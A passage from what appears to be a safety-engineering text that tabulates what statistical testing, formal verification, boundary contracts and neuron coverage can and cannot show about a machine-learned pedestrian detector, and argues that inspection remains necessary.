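| Statistical testing | Unit tests, as evidence of a miss rate under stated conditions | Evidence for rates near 1e-9 per hour, or for conditions missing from the sample |
| Formal verification | Unit tests of a written constraint, for every input in a range | A specification of "pedestrian" |
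| Boundary contract | Part of the integration evidence, by proving what the other components do with the detector's output | Evidence that the detector keeps the contract |
| Neuron coverage | Little; it can suggest further tests | Structural coverage, as evidence that the tests are thorough |

No method in the table replaces inspection. Someone inspecting the time-to-collision unit may notice a missing case that no tester or specification writer thought of. The detector's testers can find such a case only if it appears in their data, and a verification program checks only the constraints someone wrote.
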